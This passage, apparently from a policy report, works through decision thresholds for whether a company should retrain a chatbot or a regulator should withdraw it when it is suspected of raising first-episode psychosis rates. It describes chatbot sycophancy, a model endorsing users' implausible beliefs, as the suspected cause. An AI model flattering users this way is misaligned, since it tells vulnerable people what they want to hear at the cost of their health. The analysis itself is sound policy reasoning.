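Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and investigators suspect that it raises the risk of a first episode by 10%. At the average rate of 26.6 per 100,000, about 26,600 of those users would have a first episode each year even without the chatbot. A 10% increase would add about 2,660 cases.

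The company could train the model to question implausible beliefs instead of endorsing them, which would prevent half of the extra cases, or 1,330. The work and the annoyance to users whose unusual ideas are sound are together as bad as 70 episodes. C is therefore 70, H is 1,330 − 70 = 1,260, and the threshold is 70/(70 + 1,260), or about 5%. The company should make the change even if the alarm is probably false, as long as the chance that it is real is above that threshold.

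The change might cost more than assumed. *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), says that sycophancy has no universal off switch and that companies have to adjust several things, including a model's instructions and the rewards used in training. If the cost were ten times as high, C would be 700 and H only 630, so the threshold would rise to 53%.

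Suppose the regulator considers withdrawing the chatbot instead. Half of its users would stop using chatbots and half would move to a rival that is just as risky, so withdrawal would also avert 1,330 cases. But 100 million people would lose a product they use for work, study or company. If, for the average user, that loss is as bad as one hundred-thousandth of a psychotic episode, C is 1,000, H is 1,330 − 1,000 = 330, and the threshold is 1,000/1,330, or 75%. If the company had already made the design change, and the rival were as risky as the improved chatbot, withdrawal would avert only 665 further cases. That is less than the loss of 1,000, so withdrawal would do more harm than good even if the regulator were certain that the chatbot was making people ill.

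These results depend heavily on how much people would lose. If the average loss were one millionth of an episode, the threshold for withdrawal without the design change would fall from 75% to 8%. If it were one ten-thousandth, the total loss would equal 10,000 episodes and no probability could justify withdrawal. Reporting systems cannot measure this loss, because people do not file a report when a chatbot helps them through a bad night. The Danish notes described almost as many patients whom chatbots might have helped as patients whom they might have harmed. In the Society of Digital Psychiatry's survey, 38 respondents leaned towards optimism about AI for mental health, 16 towards concern, and 40 were evenly balanced.

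A system that only collects complaints can fairly be criticized for ignoring benefits. Sentinel clinics and linked records are less one-sided because they track outcomes that can fall as well as rise. If suicide attempts became less common among people who began using a chatbot than among similar people who did not, the same data could show it, though it would be as hard to establish the cause as it is for harms.

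The value of p is also a judgement. A statistically significant result does not mean a 95% chance that the harm is real, and two careful experts could look at the same reports and choose 10% and 40%. Both estimates are above the 5% threshold for the design change and below the 75% threshold for withdrawal, so the experts may not need to agree. When estimates are closer to a threshold, the independent body should publish its values for p, C and H so that others can dispute them. That body should also make the decision instead of the company, because the company would lose revenue by withdrawing a model, while users and their families would suffer most of the harm if a harmful model stayed in use.
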